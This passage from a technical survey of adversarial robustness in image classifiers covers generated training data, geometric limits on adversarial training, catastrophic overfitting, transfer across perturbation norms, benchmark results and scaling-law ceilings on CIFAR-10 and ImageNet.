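| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images raised both accuracies by about 17 points, which means that a shortage of data caused much of this network's loss of accuracy with real images alone. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, a network trained only on real images uses each one 1,000 times, compared with about once for a network trained only on generated images.

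Wu and colleagues did not stop training early. When they extended training with generated images from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.31% to 72.52%, whereas robust overfitting would have lowered it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that overfitting begins sooner when the generated images are less realistic.

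Training on so many images also makes it harder for a network to fit all of them. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images, so most images appeared only once or twice. It mislabels 6.3% of clean test images and probably some of its training images too. If it does mislabel training images, it is outside the natural solution set for this enlarged dataset, even though smaller networks can fit the original 50,000 images perfectly.

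### Why balls around the training points cover so little

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) gave a geometric reason why adversarial training needs so much data. They assume that real inputs lie on surfaces of low dimension $k$ in an input space of much higher dimension $d$. To withstand perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ on every possible input, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around these surfaces, but adversarial training checks only the balls around the training points.

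For $\ell_2$ perturbations and $n$ training points on a surface $\mathcal M$, their Theorem 5 limits the share of the tube that the balls can cover:

$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \;\le\; \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}} \cdot \frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal M)} ,$$

where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions, and $\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal M)$ is the surface's $k$-dimensional volume. The radius must be small enough that the tube does not run into itself. For a fixed training set, the bound tends to zero as $d-k$, which they call the codimension, grows.

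One of their synthetic datasets has two parallel squares, one for each class, with sides of length 20 and a distance of 2 between them. With a grid of 450 training points, every point on the squares is within 1 of a training point. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is about $3.5/d$, so the balls cover at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions and 3.5% in 100, although they cover the squares completely. Covering the whole tube in 100 dimensions would take at least 12,700 balls.

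The share is so small because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, a typical point of the tube is about 0.99 from the nearest point on a square. By Pythagoras, it is within 1 of a training point only if that training point is within about 0.14 of that nearest point. Neighbouring training points are 1.41 apart, so this rarely happens.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on this dataset with PGD at radius 1, then tested them at the points of the squares furthest from the training data. They easily found successful perturbations shorter than 1, and the length needed fell as they added dimensions. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with only 450 points resisted every attack they tried. They also prove that, on flat $k$-dimensional surfaces like these, a method that guarantees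 correct labels only inside balls around the training points can need at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is 32 times as many when $k = 10$.

The theorem describes the worst case, in which the classifier may behave arbitrarily outside the balls. In practice, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks do better and resist attacks on many test images that lie outside every training ball. The objective alone does not explain this, so some of the robustness on new images must come from how the architecture and optimiser determine the classifier's behaviour between training points.

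Nearest-neighbour classification is not a general defence either. On MNIST, perturbations of size 0.5 designed for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78%. But an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled that classifier and not the network.

### Unseen perturbations

An adversarially trained network may fail against a different attack from the one used in training, even when the norm and radius stay the same. Fast adversarial training saves compute by perturbing each image with a single gradient step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that Wide ResNets trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 61.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a radius of 4/255, but 0.00% with a radius of 8/255, although clean accuracy was still 84.89%. Researchers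 call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

In this case, training blocks the single-step attack but does not protect against other perturbations in the ball. A network can lower its training loss by making the loss strongly curved around the image, so that a single step misses the worst perturbation. Better single-step methods avoid the collapse at 8/255. Two in the same paper, one of which adds noise before the step, reach about 42%.

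#### Other norms

A network that is robust in one norm may be fragile in another because the best decision boundary depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two classes on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 3, the boundary most robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations is a sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. The boundary most robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. By their formula, the $\ell_2$ distance there is 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 3,072.

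Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to reinterpret an experiment by Schott and colleagues, who attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The network's accuracy fell to 35% under $\ell_2$ attacks and to 0% under $\ell_0$ attacks, which limit the number of pixels that change. Schott and colleagues described this as overfitting to the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did exactly what it was trained to do. They add that the two alternative models of Schott and colleagues have the same weakness. One had 80% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks but 8% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the other had 39% under $\ell_2$ attacks and 77% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

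The MNIST defence also fails against simpler changes. Galloway and colleagues cite work in which rotating images by 20 degrees before the attack, adding a constant to every pixel, or flipping five random pixels made the defended network do worse than an undefended one.

One response is to train against several kinds of perturbation at once. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one kind of perturbation must come at the expense of robustness to another. In their experiments, networks trained against several attacks were less robust to each one than networks trained against that attack alone.

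#### Robustness that carries over

ImageNet results are more encouraging. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only. Its robust accuracy beat the previous best for networks trained this way by 14.2 points against $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 2 and by 12.9 points against $\ell_1$ attacks of radius 75. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that changes to the architecture and training scheme improved robustness to unseen attacks even more than robustness to the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training.

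Part of this transfer arises because the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits allow many of the same perturbations. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 4/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1, three times the limit in the $\ell_2$ test. Training therefore covers every perturbation within the $\ell_2$ limit that changes no channel value by more than 4/255. It does not cover perturbations that make larger changes to a few pixels, so robustness to those goes beyond what the training objective requires.

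This transfer has limits. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When models were scored by their worst result over all the attacks, robustness was below random guessing. This score is very demanding, because one successful strong attack is enough to ruin it, but an attacker is free to choose that attack.

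### Current robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer reaches 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has the next best robust accuracy, 73.71%. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, appeared to raise that network's robust accuracy to 75.28%. However, under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, RobustBench lists the modified network at 73.10%, slightly below the original.

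CIFAR-100 is much harder than CIFAR-10, with ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each. Wu and colleagues' best network has 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the network of Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy in 2024. The best ImageNet entry that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from RobustBench in July 2026, a MeanSparse network, was still well below that, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained on more than a billion web images. They made this feasible by training first on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test with a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the first stage's computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

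The web images had captions instead of class labels. Captions can make finer distinctions than a fixed list of classes, and finer labels made natural training more robust on clustered data, so the captions may have contributed to the result. The comparison does not separate their effect from that of scale.

#### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of natural networks. No robust network matched the best natural one on the same dataset. Compared with natural networks of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The average difference was only 3.5 points for the weaker $\ell_2$ perturbations of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

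These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. About half of them use a related architecture because the exact one has no published result for natural training. Many of the robust networks were also trained on millions of generated images that their natural counterparts did not have. Natural networks trained on the same data might be more accurate, so the true loss of accuracy could be larger. Lower test accuracy also cannot establish whether a network has left the natural solution set.

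### How far compute and data can go

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They estimated that more computation raises accuracy less in adversarial training than in natural training. They also had difficulty reproducing some of the best methods exactly, which suggests that those methods are sensitive to small changes in set-up.

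Bartoldson and colleagues made a larger study of the same kind. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For perfectly realistic images, one of these formulas is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Less realistic images increase both $B$ and $E$. With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

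The fit helped them find better settings. They used as much computation as the previous record holder and trained a network less than a third as large on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. But the fit also predicts that with much more computation, robust accuracy will rise only slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors, while their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

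This is an extrapolation by a factor of about a billion, from one family of architectures. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has scored higher than any of these Wide ResNets, so the constants may depend on the architecture. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) provides similar evidence for networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, which lets researchers prove robustness instead of estimating it with attacks. Adding data eventually brought little improvement unless these networks also grew. This agrees with the formula's separate terms for $N$ and $D$, and with the theory that robust fitting takes extra capacity.

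#### Images that people also misread

The predicted ceiling could come from an error in the fitted formula, or some attacked images may no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the second possibility with the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals and were 25 percentage points more accurate on average.

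They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few of the four labellers could confidently recognise the original class. In about 280 of these, the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

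The study is small, but it weakens the argument that human vision proves a classifier can be both accurate and robust at 8/255. The attack targeted the network, so an attack designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The invalid images also show the limits of measuring the distance between classes in a dataset. By the distances Yang and colleagues measured, no attacked test image is within 0.18 of a training image with a different label, yet some attacked images look like they belong to another class.

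A classifier that keeps the original label on such an image counts as robust, even though a person would give a different answer. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for only part of the network's errors, and the network still trails people by about 17 points on images that people can recognise.
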